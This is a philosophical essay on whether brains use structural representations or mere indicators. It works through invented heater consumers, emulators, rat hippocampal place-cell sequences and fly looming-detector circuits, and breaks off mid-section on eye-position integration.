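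The proposal handles the anchoring problem well, but it seems to understate what structure contributes to content. "This is corner A" might get its content from indication alone, but "B is nearer to A than T is" seems to need the links as well, and a rat needs that sort of content to choose between routes. Shea and Ramsey would probably also disagree about a rat that presses the lever when one cell fires and never plans a route. For Shea, the cell already represents the corner, because the rat's success depends on the correlation. If only structure can secure the role of a representation, the cell is a relay, like the sensor in an automatic tap.

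In a 2017 book that Shea discusses, Karen Neander starts from a causal theory that ties content to biological functions, and adds second-order resemblance as a supplement for some states, such as those in perception. Suppose, for example, that a person has never seen a certain shade of blue but has seen the shades on either side of it. A brain state that lies between the states for those two shades could then represent the missing one, even though that shade has never caused it. Shea welcomes this result, which his own theory shares. But he treats structural correspondence as an alternative basis for content, and he doesn't limit it to relations of similarity or distance. He thinks, for instance, that the order in which brain states follow one another might represent which events lead to which.

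Deciding whether structure supplements correlation as a ground of content or is an alternative to it would take a real system that exploits a structure with no causal or correlational anchor. Shea's ant trail and ten-stage cycle have such structures, but both examples are invented. The planning rat is a real case, but it fits both theories because its cells respond to places and are linked to one another.

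Miłkowski's criticism of Gładziejewski concerns status more than content. He thinks Gładziejewski went wrong by relying on Ramsey's typology of representations, and he recommends a more pluralist account. Shea's theory is pluralist in the relevant sense, since on it a cell in a rat that only presses a lever represents the rat's corner, and the same cell can be part of a map if the rat begins to plan.

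## Whether a system uses the relations among its states

Morgan and his opponents agree that a thermostat's states match temperatures in structure. They disagree about whether the thermostat uses this match or merely has it. Much of the earlier dispute could be about words, but this disagreement is substantive, because a device that uses the relations among its states should respond differently when someone rearranges those states.

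### A match can always be found

Finding a match does not settle the matter, for a reason that first came up in a dispute about physics. Bertrand Russell held that all our empirical knowledge in physics concerns only structure, as Landini (2018) explains in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*. Roughly, we could learn from physics the pattern of relations among things in the world, but not what the things or the relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that such knowledge would amount to very little.

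Suppose a firm has four employees and a box contains four objects. Someone claims that some relation among the objects has the same structure as "is the boss of" has in the firm. The claim must be true, because we can pair each object with an employee and define a matching relation among the objects, as with the codes of the digital thermostat. A relation in this thin sense is just a list of ordered pairs. Four objects give 16 ordered pairs (counting each object paired with itself), so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such lists, and they include every possible structure for four things. We therefore learn only how many objects are in the box.

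Russell could have answered that he meant only important relations. But Newman thought a distinction between important and trivial relations would be much harder to defend. A theorist of representation can draw this distinction more easily, by counting a relation among vehicles as important if it affects what the consumer does.

Maley adds another restriction, that the relations must be natural, meaning that they belong to the magnitudes themselves, as "shorter than" does. He imagines a thermometer whose column stands at 12 cm for 0 °C, 44 cm for 1 °C and 5 cm for 2 °C. Under an invented order in which 12 cm comes before 44 cm and 44 cm before 5 cm, this thermometer preserves the order of temperatures, but Maley denies that this makes it a structural representation. His requirement rules out arbitrary lists of pairs, but it doesn't show that anything uses the relations that remain. The heights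 in an ordinary thermometer keep their natural order even if its only reader looks up each height in a table.

### A heater with two consumers

An invented heater illustrates the difference. It aims to keep a room at 20 °C and can blow warm or cold air. A sensor produces a reading of the room's temperature, and a consumer turns the reading into an output. An output of +3 means "warm the room by 3 degrees", and −13 means "cool it by 13 degrees". The heater comes in two versions:

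- Consumer A looks up a stored response for each reading. Its entry for 17 is +3, and its entry for 33 is −13.
- Consumer B has no entries. It outputs 20 minus the reading.

For any reading in A's table, the two versions do the same thing. Suppose someone rewires the sensor so that it reads 33 when the room is at 17 °C and 17 when the room is at 33 °C. All other readings stay the same.

| Room | New reading | Output needed | A or B before repair | A with two entries exchanged |
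|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 °C | 33 | +3 | −13 | +3 |
| 33 °C | 17 | −13 | +3 | −13 |

At first both versions fail, and in the same way, so failure after a swap is not yet evidence that a consumer uses relations. The difference lies in the repair. A works again once an engineer exchanges its entries for 17 and 33. B has no entries to exchange, and putting another number in place of 20 won't help. The number would have to be 36 to give +3 for a reading of 33, and 4 to give −13 for a reading of 17, while all the other readings still need 20. The engineer has to replace the rule. (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's scrambled thermostat keeps working because they let each shape have the effect that suits its new cause, which is possible only in a device like A.)

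The result is reversed if the sensor instead reads 5 degrees too high at every temperature, so that the differences between readings are still correct. The engineer can then repair B by changing 20 to 25. If A has an entry for each whole degree from 0 to 40, the engineer has to change all 41 entries.

The two versions also differ in new situations. If the engineer wrote entries only for temperatures the room had already reached, and the room had never been at 25 °C, A has no response to a reading of 25, while B correctly outputs −5. With a complete table, A would do everything that B does. Success in a new case is therefore evidence that a consumer uses relations, but not proof, because its table might be long enough to include that case. A consumer that fails might only have a table that is too short.

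### Artiga's definition and its tests

Artiga starts by defining a structural representation broadly, as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence between a set of vehicles and a target domain to accomplish some task. For evidence that a mechanism uses the correspondence, he adopts Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's test of whether its success rises and falls with the degree of match.

In the heater example, the swap weakens the match and makes A fail too, until someone exchanges the entries. So a fair test has to disturb the relations while each state keeps its own correct cause and effect, as Artiga's imagined injection does for the cricket.

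His example closest to consumer B is template matching, which insects, fish, chickens and rodents use to find their way back to food. The animal stores a snapshot of the scene around the food, compares it with the present view, and moves to reduce the difference. Researchers still disagree about how bees compute the difference, but several models involve subtraction or ratios. The snapshot corresponds to the food's location, the present view to the animal's location, and the difference between them to the remaining distance. A table of responses to familiar views would not help a bee approaching from a new direction.

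Artiga's case for associative learning is weaker. He argues that a learned link between two stimuli already meets his stricter definition, on which relations among vehicles must help to explain success. He imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Bees nearby learn to associate pink with nectar, while bees beside a sunflower field learn to associate yellow with nectar. When the paint disappears, only the garden bees can no longer use colour to find food. Artiga explains the difference by saying that the sunflower bees have a strong neural link that matches a robust causal link between colour and nectar, and the garden bees don't. But once the paint has gone, pink no longer correlates with nectar, which is enough to explain the failure. The learned link might be just an entry in a table like A's.

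Artiga accepts that associative learning probably lacks a component that responds to the strength of the link, which Shea requires. But he finds a candidate for such a component in the timing of neural activity. In an experiment by Kreiter and Singer, two cells in a macaque's visual cortex fired in synchrony when a single bar crossed the areas to which both cells respond, but not when two separate bars did. If later neurons detect the synchrony, the brain could use it to register that two features belong to one object. To test whether the brain uses the synchrony, an experimenter could disturb the timing without changing how often either cell fires. Artiga cautions that the role of these neural rhythms is still speculative.

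### What a new key costs

Nirshberg and Shapiro's reply about keys also applies to the heater. Suppose the engineer leaves B's rule alone and puts a converter between the rewired sensor and B. The converter turns 17 into 33 and 33 into 17, and passes on all other readings unchanged. B now works, and one could say that the swapped readings still matched the temperatures under the right key.

This is correct in one respect, since the relations a consumer uses need not be visible in the vehicles. A digital version of B might receive 17 as 10001 and store 20 as 10100. A circuit that subtracts binary numbers would find a difference of 3, even though neither pattern is taller or heavier than the other.

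However, the converter is a small table, so the repaired heater is partly like A. The consumer has restored a match, but the vehicles with the right relations are now the converter's outputs, and the sensor's own readings have become items on a list.

Correcting the readings also takes more information when they are more disordered. With 41 possible readings, there are 820 pairs that someone might have swapped, so an engineer would need about 10 yes-or-no questions to identify the right pair. If someone shuffled all 41 readings at random, identifying the new arrangement would take about 165 questions, and the converter would need an entry for nearly every reading. It couldn't convert a reading without an entry, so B could no longer handle 25 °C without having encountered it before.

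A defender of the reply could avoid these difficulties by counting a key even when no part of the device contains it. But then A would also use the order of temperatures, since an observer can always write down a key that puts A's readings in order. The same would be true of any other device whose states vary reliably, and Newman's problem would return.

### One kind of representation or four

Maley's larger claim is that structural representation is simply analog representation, often in more dimensions. On his account, an analog representation has a property whose amount specifies the amount of something else. As the represented quantity rises, the property rises too, or stays level until the change is large enough to register. A thermometer that moves in steps of 1 cm for each degree from 0 to 100 °C is still analog, even though it has only 101 heights for a continuous range of temperatures.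 A digital display is not analog. As Maley points out in *Structural and Analog Representation*, 74 cm is literally taller than 73 cm, whereas "74" is just a different sequence of digits from "73".

The height of a thermometer's column varies over time, while the shade of grey in a greyscale photograph varies across the paper in two dimensions. The shades match amounts of light, and positions on the paper match positions in the scene. A simple floor plan has only the match between positions. Each mark is either there or not, but the directions and distances between marks match those in the building.

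This explains how a thermometer and a map can have the same kind of structure, but not whether anything uses that structure. Maley deliberately separates a representation from the computations that operate on it. If the heater's sensor were a column of mercury, consumers A and B would read the same structural representation and differ only in their computations. His account also excludes the digital version of B, because binary codes are not magnitudes, even though B's subtraction depends on relations among them. Maley classifies formats, while Gładziejewski and Miłkowski classify systems by what their success depends on, so the two classifications can differ for the same device and both be correct.

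Sprevak and Fallon (2026), in *Intro to the Symposium*, remark on how little agreement there is about what "representation" means. Facchin makes a similar complaint about "structural representation" in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, where he separates four things that share the name:

- A structural map is a single vehicle whose parts stand in relations that match those among the parts of its target. It must also meet Gładziejewski's other three conditions.
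- A structural simulation is a set of computational states whose transitions match changes in the target, as when a program subtracts each sale from a shop's stock.
- A structural space is the ordered range of states that every graded indicator has, such as the heights of a thermometer's column.
- Structural dynamics is the match in timing that Facchin attributes to every indicator.

On this division, no indicator is a structural map or a structural simulation. A single thermometer reading has no inner structure that matches the structure of a temperature. Facchin therefore withdraws his earlier claim that indicators are structural maps, on which his case against Gładziejewski's conditions depended. He also thinks the disputants changed the subject without noticing. For example, Ramsey distinguished indicators from simulations, and Morgan replied with an argument about spaces or perhaps dynamics.

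Maley objects that the division separates things that belong together. Under the division, a thermometer counts as many vehicles, one for each height, but a weather map compiled from many thermometers seems to be a single vehicle. He also sees no need for a separate category of dynamics, because he regards time as just another dimension along which a representation can vary. He thinks the category of simulations is too broad, since almost any program that represents something changing would qualify.

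The weather map shows that the same readings can belong to a space or to a map. A map makes some uses easier, because a reader can compare two towns at a glance, whereas a reader with one thermometer has to remember the earlier reading. But neither scheme separates A from B, because mercury heights form a structural space whether the consumer looks them up or subtracts them.

### Why a two-state device looks like both

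Suppose the heater's sensor can give only two readings, 17 and 33. After the swap, the consumer must output −13 for a reading of 17 and +3 for a reading of 33. Exchanging two entries repairs A, as before. But now B is just as easy to repair, because the rule

output = reading − 30

gives −13 and +3. Two points always lie on a straight line, so a simple rule can replace any table with two numerical entries. A third reading brings the difference back. At 20 °C the heater should do nothing, but the new rule gives −10.

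Two states can be ordered in only two ways, while three can be ordered in 6 and 41 in about 3 × 10⁴⁹, so the swap test barely applies to a two-state device. This explains why springN, the last of Nirshberg and Shapiro's springs, looks like both an indicator and a structural representation. Its two lengths are in the same order as the loads, but rearranging them cannot show whether a consumer uses that order or just responds to each length separately.

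Maley tries to sort two-state devices by asking whether they could become more sensitive. He points out that springN needs a hidden upper limit. A scale that jumped at every 100 kg would jump again at 200 kg, so it can act as a switch only if its capacity is below 200 kg. With that limit, Maley accepts springN as a limiting case of a structural representation, because a finer spring could register more of the differences in weight.

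Maley doesn't accept that every detector is a limiting case. A supermarket conveyor belt might stop when a sensor finds that the nearest item is closer than some set distance, or when an item interrupts a beam of light. One could refine the distance sensor to register more distances. But he argues that an item can't be more or less present, so the beam has no underlying magnitude to register and is not a limiting case.

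The distinction is real, but it concerns what an engineer could build next. As things stand, both detectors have two states, and the belt's motor responds to them in the same way. (A real beam also has some width, so it would dim gradually as a carton slid into it, although Maley could say that this measures the carton's position rather than its presence.)

### Partial reliance

When a system has more than two states, a consumer can use some relations among them and ignore others. Consumer C blows warm air when the reading is below 20 and cold air when it is above. If a fault stretches the top of the scale so that 33 °C reads as 60, C still cools the room, because 60 is above 20, but B outputs −40 instead of −13. Swapping the readings for 17 °C and 33 °C makes both consumers respond wrongly. C therefore relies on a reading's place in the order, but not on its distance from 20.

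Even a single output can depend partly on relations. Consumer D stores two entries, +5 for a reading of 15 and −15 for a reading of 35, and interpolates linearly between them. A reading of 25 is halfway between 15 and 35, so D outputs −5, which is halfway between +5 and −15. This output depends on both stored entries and on where 25 lies between them. If the engineer adds an entry for every 5 degrees, D has smaller gaps to fill. With an entry for every reading the sensor can give, D works exactly as A does.

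Nirshberg and Shapiro are therefore right that a smooth series can connect devices that rely heavily on relations among their states with devices that don't rely on them at all. But Gładziejewski and Miłkowski can still say that looking up an entry and working out a value from its neighbours are different kinds of operation, since a device can do either without the other. The difference of degree is in how much a system's success depends on each operation. An ant that followed memorised turns near its nest and compared snapshots further away would use both, and the balance could shift as it learned the route.

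## Whether a state can work when its target is absent

Consumer B in the heater uses relations among temperature readings, but only when the sensor sends it a reading. Many people expect a real internal model to have decouplability, the ability to work without current causal input from its target. On this view, decouplability distinguishes maps from detectors. A family can use a map to plan a drive through a distant town, but nobody can use a smoke alarm to think through a fire that hasn't started.

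A vehicle can be free of its target in more than one way, however. Suppose that someone cuts the cable to the heater's sensor. An engineer could have prepared the heater for this by giving it any of three abilities:

- Running on: the heater stores the last reading and acts on it for another ten minutes.
- Running ahead: the heater works out from its latest readings how cold the room will be in half an hour, and starts warming it early.
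- Offline use: on a hot day in July, the owner has the heater calculate how much power it would need in January if he knocked down a wall.

To run on after its target is gone, a system needs only a state that lasts, such as the charge on the capacitor in Facchin's smoke detector. To run ahead of its target, it needs a process that moves from one state to the next without new input. For offline use, that process must also be able to start from a condition that no sensor has detected and finish without triggering the usual response, so that a heater, for example, doesn't blow warm air in July.

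### Tasks that call for a stand-in

The owner's question about January is the sort of task that Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing*, called "representation-hungry", because it concerns something absent, non-existent or merely possible. Morgan quotes a later example of Clark's, counting the windows of one's New York apartment while on holiday in Rome. No light from those windows reaches Rome, so something else has to guide the count, and an internal stand-in is the obvious candidate. John Locke had argued in a similar way that the things people remember or imagine are not themselves in the mind, so a sign or representation of them must be. (Some philosophers reply that nobody has shown that theories without representations must fail to explain such tasks.)

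Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open what kind of stand-in the brain uses. Morgan points out that Clark and Ramsey use the term differently. For Clark, a stand-in is something a system can manipulate without a direct causal connection to the thing it stands in for. For Ramsey, it is something that helps a system succeed because it shares the structure of that thing. Shared structure may explain why offline manipulation is useful, but a system can also use shared structure while in contact with its target, as a driver does when checking a road map against the landmarks outside.

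In Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's account of offline use, the mechanism transforms a structural representation's vehicle under its own control, and a consumer uses the result, for instance to choose between two actions. The choice must also tend to be better the more closely the transformations resemble what would really have happened. Without this last requirement, a roulette wheel spun to choose a holiday would count as a structural representation used offline.

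### Emulators

Rick Grush's theory of emulators shows how one mechanism could act before its input arrives and also work offline. An emulator is an internal model that predicts the result of a motor command. Morgan notes that "emulator" is Grush's name for what motor neuroscientists call a forward model, and that even Ramsey accepts emulators as structural representations.

The brain needs such predictions because the senses are slow. If a hand moves at 1 metre per second and news of its position takes a tenth of a second to arrive, the hand is already 10 cm further on. An emulator receives a copy of the command to the muscles and computes where the hand should be by now. When a report from the senses arrives, the brain can use it to correct the prediction. A simple rule for doing so is

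x = p + K(s − p),

where p is the predicted position, s is the position according to the senses, x is the resulting estimate, and K is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose p is 50 cm and s is 54 cm. If K is 1, the estimate is 54 cm, the emulator contributes nothing, and x is an ordinary indicator of what the senses report. If K is 0.5, the estimate is 52 cm. If K is 0, the estimate is 50 cm and the senses contribute nothing. With K at 0 and the command blocked before it reaches the muscles, the same process could serve to imagine a movement, and Grush meant his theory to cover imagery as well as movement.

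Dependence on input therefore comes in degrees. But K doesn't measure whether the emulator uses relations among its states, since an emulator could look up each prediction in a table. For example, an emulator with states for ten positions in a row could have a table entry for the command "one step right" at each position, so 3 leads to 4, 4 leads to 5, and so on.

Even this emulator needs the right links between its states if it runs for several steps without input. Suppose a fault makes state 4 lead to state 7 instead of state 5. With K at 1, the fault does no harm, because each new report replaces the prediction. With K at 0, three predicted steps from position 3 end at 8 instead of 6. The longer the emulator runs without input, the more its success depends on whether "leads to" among its states matches "is one step left of" among positions. This dependence is probably the best reason for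 associating decoupling with structure. But it doesn't apply to running on, since a heater that holds its last reading has no steps to link.

### Plants, imagery and the toy car

Morgan considers using decouplability to rescue Ramsey's distinction, but rejects it, citing several examples. The plant *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves overnight towards where the sun will rise, and keeps doing so for several days without sunlight. *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of mustard, prepares a chemical defence overnight against the insects that will feed on it, and can also do this without sunlight. Both plants rely on a circadian clock.

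Morgan's point that these plants have no minds does little to show that decoupling fails to separate maps from detectors, because he regards the plant's clock as a structural representation and a defender of maps could agree. The plants also have only the weaker forms of decoupling. The clock keeps running in the dark and anticipates the dawn, but nothing suggests that *Lavatera* can work out where the sun would rise at another latitude while its leaves stay still. Morgan partly concedes this when he says that anyone who wants "offline" to distinguish mental representation must give the word a richer meaning.

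His other examples bear more directly on the distinction. He cites feature detectors that seem to become active during mental imagery, and the connectionists of the 1980s, who had also planned for offline work. In 1986, David Rumelhart and his colleagues described a network that would take a proposed action as input and produce an interpretation of what would happen. So a theorist who says that receptors by definition can't work offline isn't talking about the receptors that Ramsey criticised.

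It is less clear what a feature detector contributes to imagery. In a flight simulator, the oil warning light comes on when the program calculates that the simulated engine has lost pressure. The light is the same as the one in a real cockpit and works without its target, but the program contains the model of the engine, and the light only displays a result. An edge detector that other parts of the brain activate during imagery could have the same role. If so, offline activity in a detector is evidence that the system contains a model, but not that the detector is the model.

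Ramsey's toy car raises the opposite problem. Morgan says that the car's S-shaped groove can't "in any sense" operate offline, because it works only by being coupled to the car's motion. Yet Gładziejewski counts the same groove as decouplable in his weak sense. They disagree because they have different couplings in mind. The road has no effect on the groove, so the groove is decouplable if that means working without causal input from its target. But it steers the car only while the car is rolling along the road, so it can't be used offline, when its target is absent. Anyone who accepts the groove as a structural representation therefore has to admit that offline use isn't necessary for being one.

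### What rats' brains do before a turn

The best animal evidence for offline use comes from the rat hippocampus. Researchers record many place cells while a rat runs about, learn which cells fire where, and then decode a position from the firing. The decoded position is usually where the rat is, but sometimes it is somewhere else.

In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from the CA3 region of the hippocampus while rats ran mazes with T-shaped choice points. As a rat made its decision, the position decoded from its neural activity swept forward down one path and then the other. It swept ahead of the animal more than behind it. If the cells were only loosely correlated with places, there would be no reason to expect this forward bias.

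Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found activity in rats that alternated regularly between two upcoming maze paths at 8 Hz, representing each path for about an eighth of a second at a time. The rat took at most one of the two paths on each run, so at least half of this activity represented a path it did not take.

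In a larger test, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, trained four rats in an arena 2 metres square with 36 wells that could hold liquid chocolate. Each rat alternated between searching for chocolate in an unpredictable well and returning for the next reward to a home well, whose position the experimenters changed each day. For the first 19 trials of a day, each journey home began from a well that had not yet served as a starting point, so the rat could not repeat a learned route.

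The experimenters recorded from 103 to 250 active cells per session. When the rat paused, the cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path across the arena. The 2,028 sequences lasted 103.6 milliseconds on average and covered 40 to 199 cm, moving far faster than a rat can run. Each had a P-value of 0.02 or less when compared with shuffled data.

Sequences that began away from home ended at the home well more often than at any other well. They matched the path the rat was about to take much better than the path it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. The match also held when the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, and the home well then featured less in the sequences. The direction the rat was facing did not explain the result.

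The new routes matter most to the dispute about structure, because a store of past journeys, each with its own entry, would not contain them. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* describes a computer model that generates such sequences, including new routes across familiar ground, from a memory of the goal and the links among place cells. The model stores no individual routes. So the links could play the role that Shea's account gives them, though a successful model doesn't prove that rats generate the sequences the same way.

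These sequences are awkward for a theory on which each cell simply indicates the rat's position. If the cells for the home well fire while the rat sits a metre away, then Pr(rat is at home | cells fire) goes down, and each sequence is a string of false alarms. However, nearly all the sequences coincided with sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity. A circuit that could detect ripples could therefore rely on a different probability,

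Pr(rat is at home | cells fire and there is no ripple),

which can stay high however often the cells fire in ripples. The same cells could then indicate the rat's position while it runs and serve as parts of a map while it rests. Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings are compatible with such a circuit but do not identify one.

How absent the target is depends on what one takes it to be. The home well already exists in the same arena as the rat, and only the journey to it lies in the future. *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* reports a case closer to a merely possible target. It found sequences for part of a maze that rats had seen but not yet explored, and only where they had also seen a sign of reward. Reviewers urged caution about the claim that the rats were constructing paths they desired. If the sequences' function was to represent the way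 to the food, one would expect most of them to run forwards, but they ran backwards just as often.

### Whether the sequences guide the choice

A sequence that matches the coming path need not cause the rat to take it, since both could result from a decision made elsewhere in the brain. Replay, the rapid firing of place cells in the order of an earlier journey, also occurs during sleep. Researchers have commonly taken it to strengthen memories, according to the review *Is there a pilot in the brain*. In the experiment by Kay and colleagues, the alternation grew stronger as rats approached the decision point, but Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths* reports that the alternation did not appear to directly control which path they chose.

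Pfeiffer and Foster cite more direct evidence from experiments that used electrical stimulation to interrupt ripples as they occurred. Interrupting ripples in waking rats affected working memory, which holds what matters at the moment, but not memory for fixed facts about a task. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* describes another limit on the role of the hippocampus, as its title indicates. Both results make sense if the hippocampus matters most when the goal keeps changing, as it did in the arena with 36 wells.

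Researchers also disagree about which sequences carry information about goals. Wikenheiser and Redish (2015), in *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, link goals to sequences within cycles of theta, a slower rhythm that is strong while rats move. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* reports that ripples quickly came to represent a goal without any goal-oriented theta sequences. Altamira-Camacho, Lopez-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task*, imaged the hippocampus of mice searching for water and found activity that differed between overlapping routes. But such activity can distinguish routes while the animal is walking them, so it is not by itself evidence of planning.

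Interrupting ripples also does not meet the test Gładziejewski and Miłkowski propose, because it removes the sequences altogether. To find out whether the rat exploits their resemblance to the maze, an experimenter would have to change the path a sequence traces without suppressing the sequence, and see whether the rat then chooses worse. Some of these sequences probably contribute to some choices, but nobody has shown that they help because their structure matches the maze's.

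### Rats that move things with place cells

*Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface* (Lai, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) tested whether rats can activate the code for a distant place at will. A rat in a harness ran on a ball to move through a virtual arena towards a tall cue that marked the reward. After about 40 minutes and 120 trials, the experimenters used recordings of the rat's hippocampal activity to train a decoder, a program that estimated its position from that activity every 100 milliseconds. They then disconnected the ball, so the rat could move through the arena only by producing activity that the decoder would translate into another position.

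Three of the four rats succeeded. Their trials averaged 15.1 seconds, compared with 6.9 seconds when they ran, and the decoder accounted for a few seconds of the difference. The rat kept still in 10 of 161 trials and reached the goal in all 10.

In the other task, the rat stayed at the centre of the arena and moved a virtual object with its neural activity. It received a reward for as long as the object touched the cue. Lai and colleagues counted 38 periods of at least 8 seconds in which the rat did not move the ball. In 34 of them, it was directing the object to the goal or holding it there. The longest period lasted 44 seconds. Performance did not depend on the brief bursts of activity in which replay occurs, so the experiment does not show whether rats can control replay.

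Forty-four seconds is much longer than a tenth of a second, and activity lasting that long is hard to describe as an accidental repeat of an earlier run. But the rat could see the goal cue throughout, so the place was distant but not hidden. The consumer was also an artificial decoder, which the experimenters had trained to turn each pattern of activity into a position. The rats may therefore have learned which pattern went with which sight without planning a route.

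*Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* reports an experiment in which rats were rewarded for activating the code for a place that the experimenters had chosen, without any cue to prompt them. The rats learned to do this, and when the experimenters chose a new place, they activated the code for that place instead. The decoded position typically jumped straight to the target without passing through the places in between.

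### Which line decoupling follows

The jump matters because it separates offline use from the use of structure. The reward depended only on whether the rat activated one particular code. If the rat produced that code directly, without using its links to the codes for other places, then its success depended on a single entry in a list, even though it was nowhere near the place. (Its brain may have used the links to find the code, but the task didn't require this.) Examples are therefore available for all four combinations:

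| | Used only with the target present | Used while the target is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Each state used separately** | oil light, consumer A | one code for a distant place, activated for a reward |
| **Relations among states used** | groove in the toy car, consumer B | planning a new route with linked place cells |

Decoupling therefore does not separate structural representations from indicators. It is not necessary for structural representation, because the groove and consumer B use relations without working offline. Nor is it sufficient, because a system can hold on to a single state, or call one up, without using any relations. Decoupling and the use of relations occur together when a system has to take several steps without input and reach a new result, as a rat does if it plans a route from a well where it has never started before. Success at such a task is good evidence that the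 system uses relations among its states. That evidence comes from the new combination of steps, however, and consumer B can provide similar evidence with its target present, by responding correctly to a temperature it has never met.

Decoupling also varies in degree, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept, but a single scale probably couldn't rank all the cases. *Lavatera* keeps turning its leaves toward the sunrise for days without sunlight, whereas a hippocampal sequence lasts only a tenth of a second. But the rat's sequences can switch to another goal when the rat is about to go elsewhere, while the plant's leaves always turn toward the next sunrise.

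## What neural population codes show

Most of the devices in the earlier sections have one state at a time, such as a lit lamp, a stretched spring or a single temperature reading. Brains usually rely on many neurons with overlapping sensitivities, whose joint activity neuroscientists call a population code. This complicates the dispute about detectors and maps, because anything that reads many cells at once has to combine their responses, and only some ways of combining them use relations among the cells.

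### Reading many cells at once

A neuron's tuning curve gives its average firing rate for each value of a stimulus. Suppose a cell fires 40 times per second when an object moves in the cell's preferred direction, and one fewer time per second for each degree away from it. Three such cells prefer 0°, 30° and 60°. An object moving at 20° makes them fire 20, 30 and 0 times per second.

No single cell's firing rate identifies the direction. The middle cell would fire at 30 whether the object were moving at 20° or 40°. But the first cell is firing at 20, and it would be silent at 40°, so the two rates together identify the direction as 20°.

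Pooling also reduces noise. Suppose each cell on its own gives an estimate with a typical error of σ = 6°. If the errors are independent, the average of n estimates has a typical error of σ/√n, or 2° for nine cells. Neurons that share inputs tend to share errors too. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

σ √[ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n ].

With ρ = 0.1, nine cells give an error of about 2.7°, and no number of cells can bring it below about 1.9°.

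Now suppose the object becomes fainter and all three rates halve, to 10, 15 and 0. The middle cell's rate has changed although the direction hasn't. The ratio between the first two cells' rates is still 2 to 3, and in this example only a direction of 20° produces that ratio. A brain that read the ratio would be using a relation between cells. Like the difference between the signals from the two eyes, this still isn't structural representation on Shea's account, because the ratio stands for a single direction.

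A simple way to read a population is to give each cell a weight and add up the results:

D = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where r is a cell's firing rate and w is its weight. If someone exchanged the sensitivities of two cells and also exchanged their weights, D would stay the same for every stimulus. In this respect the sum works like consumer A's table, however many cells it includes. The situation changes when the cells are connected to one another, because exchanging two cells' inputs and outputs then leaves each with the wrong neighbours.

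### Which way a fly jumps

A dark shape that expands quickly in a fly's view is probably something about to hit or eat the fly. On each side of the fly's brain, about 60 LC4 neurons respond to these looming shapes, each in its own small part of the visual field. Dombrovski, Peek and colleagues investigated how these neurons help the fly jump away from a threat rather than towards it (*Synaptic gradients transform object location to action*, 2023).

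Experimenters used light to activate several of the fly's descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Activating DNp11 made flies lean and take off forwards, while activating DNp02 made them lean backwards. When the experimenters activated DNp02 together with DNp04, which on its own produced takeoffs in all directions, most takeoffs were backwards.

Electron-microscope reconstructions of the brain show that an individual LC4 cell makes anywhere from 1 to 75 synapses with a given descending neuron. Cells with fields of view further forward make more synapses onto DNp02, and cells with fields of view further back make more onto DNp11. In recordings, DNp02 fired 44 times across all trials when the shape loomed further forward and 13 times when it loomed further back, and DNp11 showed the opposite trend. A model based on the cells' fields of view and synapse counts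 reproduced both patterns.

The silencing experiments gave less clear results. With DNp02 silenced, most flies jumped straight at a shape that loomed in front of them, as expected. Silencing DNp11 had a similar effect, though one might have expected it to impair escapes from threats behind. Dombrovski and colleagues suggest that more neurons may control forward jumps than backward ones, and that a resting fly tends to jump forward anyway.

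Among LC4 cells, the relation "makes more synapses onto DNp02 than" roughly matches "looks further forward than". This order lets the fly get a direction from an array of detectors, so it uses the array partly as a map. However, the descending neurons seem to roughly add up weighted inputs. *Morphology and synapse topography optimize linear encoding of synapse numbers in Drosophila* describes a linear encoding of synapse numbers in such neurons. If a forward-looking cell and a backward-looking cell exchanged both their fields of view and their synapse counts, the sums would be the same and the fly should escape as before.

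The same LC4 cells also connect to the giant fibre, a descending neuron that triggers the fastest takeoffs. The title of *Azimuthal invariance to looming stimuli in the Drosophila giant fiber escape circuit* indicates that this circuit responds the same way whatever the threat's horizontal direction. The giant fibre therefore uses LC4 input to detect a threat but not its horizontal direction, while other consumers use that input to tell front from back.

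A later experiment came closer to intervening on relations. Dombrovski, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular gradients shape synaptic specificity of a visuomotor transformation*, studied another type of looming detector, LPLC2, which has about 100 cells on each side of the brain. Cells that detect threats from above make more synapses onto the giant fibre than cells that detect threats from below, and the higher the threat came from, the larger the share of takeoffs that were fast. The cells that detect threats from above also contain more Dpr13, a protein that helps determine the number of synapses.

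The experimenters increased the activity of the gene for Dpr13 in all the LPLC2 cells. The gene's output rose by 193% in the lower-looking cells but only by 39% in the upper-looking ones, so the difference in output between the two groups shrank. Fast takeoffs became more common for threats at eye level and stayed as common for threats from high above, so their frequency no longer varied significantly with elevation. The flies still detected the threats but no longer distinguished between them by elevation.

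This result is as consistent with a list of weights as with a map. The change apparently strengthened the lower-looking cells' own effects on the giant fibre, and raising the low entries in any list would flatten the response. Removing the gene also abolished the difference, for reasons that are still unclear. The order among the cells may matter mostly during development, when a gradient in one protein can help set about 100 connection strengths without a separate instruction for each cell.

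### A network that holds the eyes still

After the eyes jump to a new point, their muscles need a steady signal to keep them there. The command for the jump is only a brief burst, which specifies a velocity. To get a position from it, the brain has to integrate, or add up velocity over time:

E(t) = E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ v(s) ds.

A burst that moves the eyes at 200° per second for a twentieth of a second should leave them 10° from where they started.

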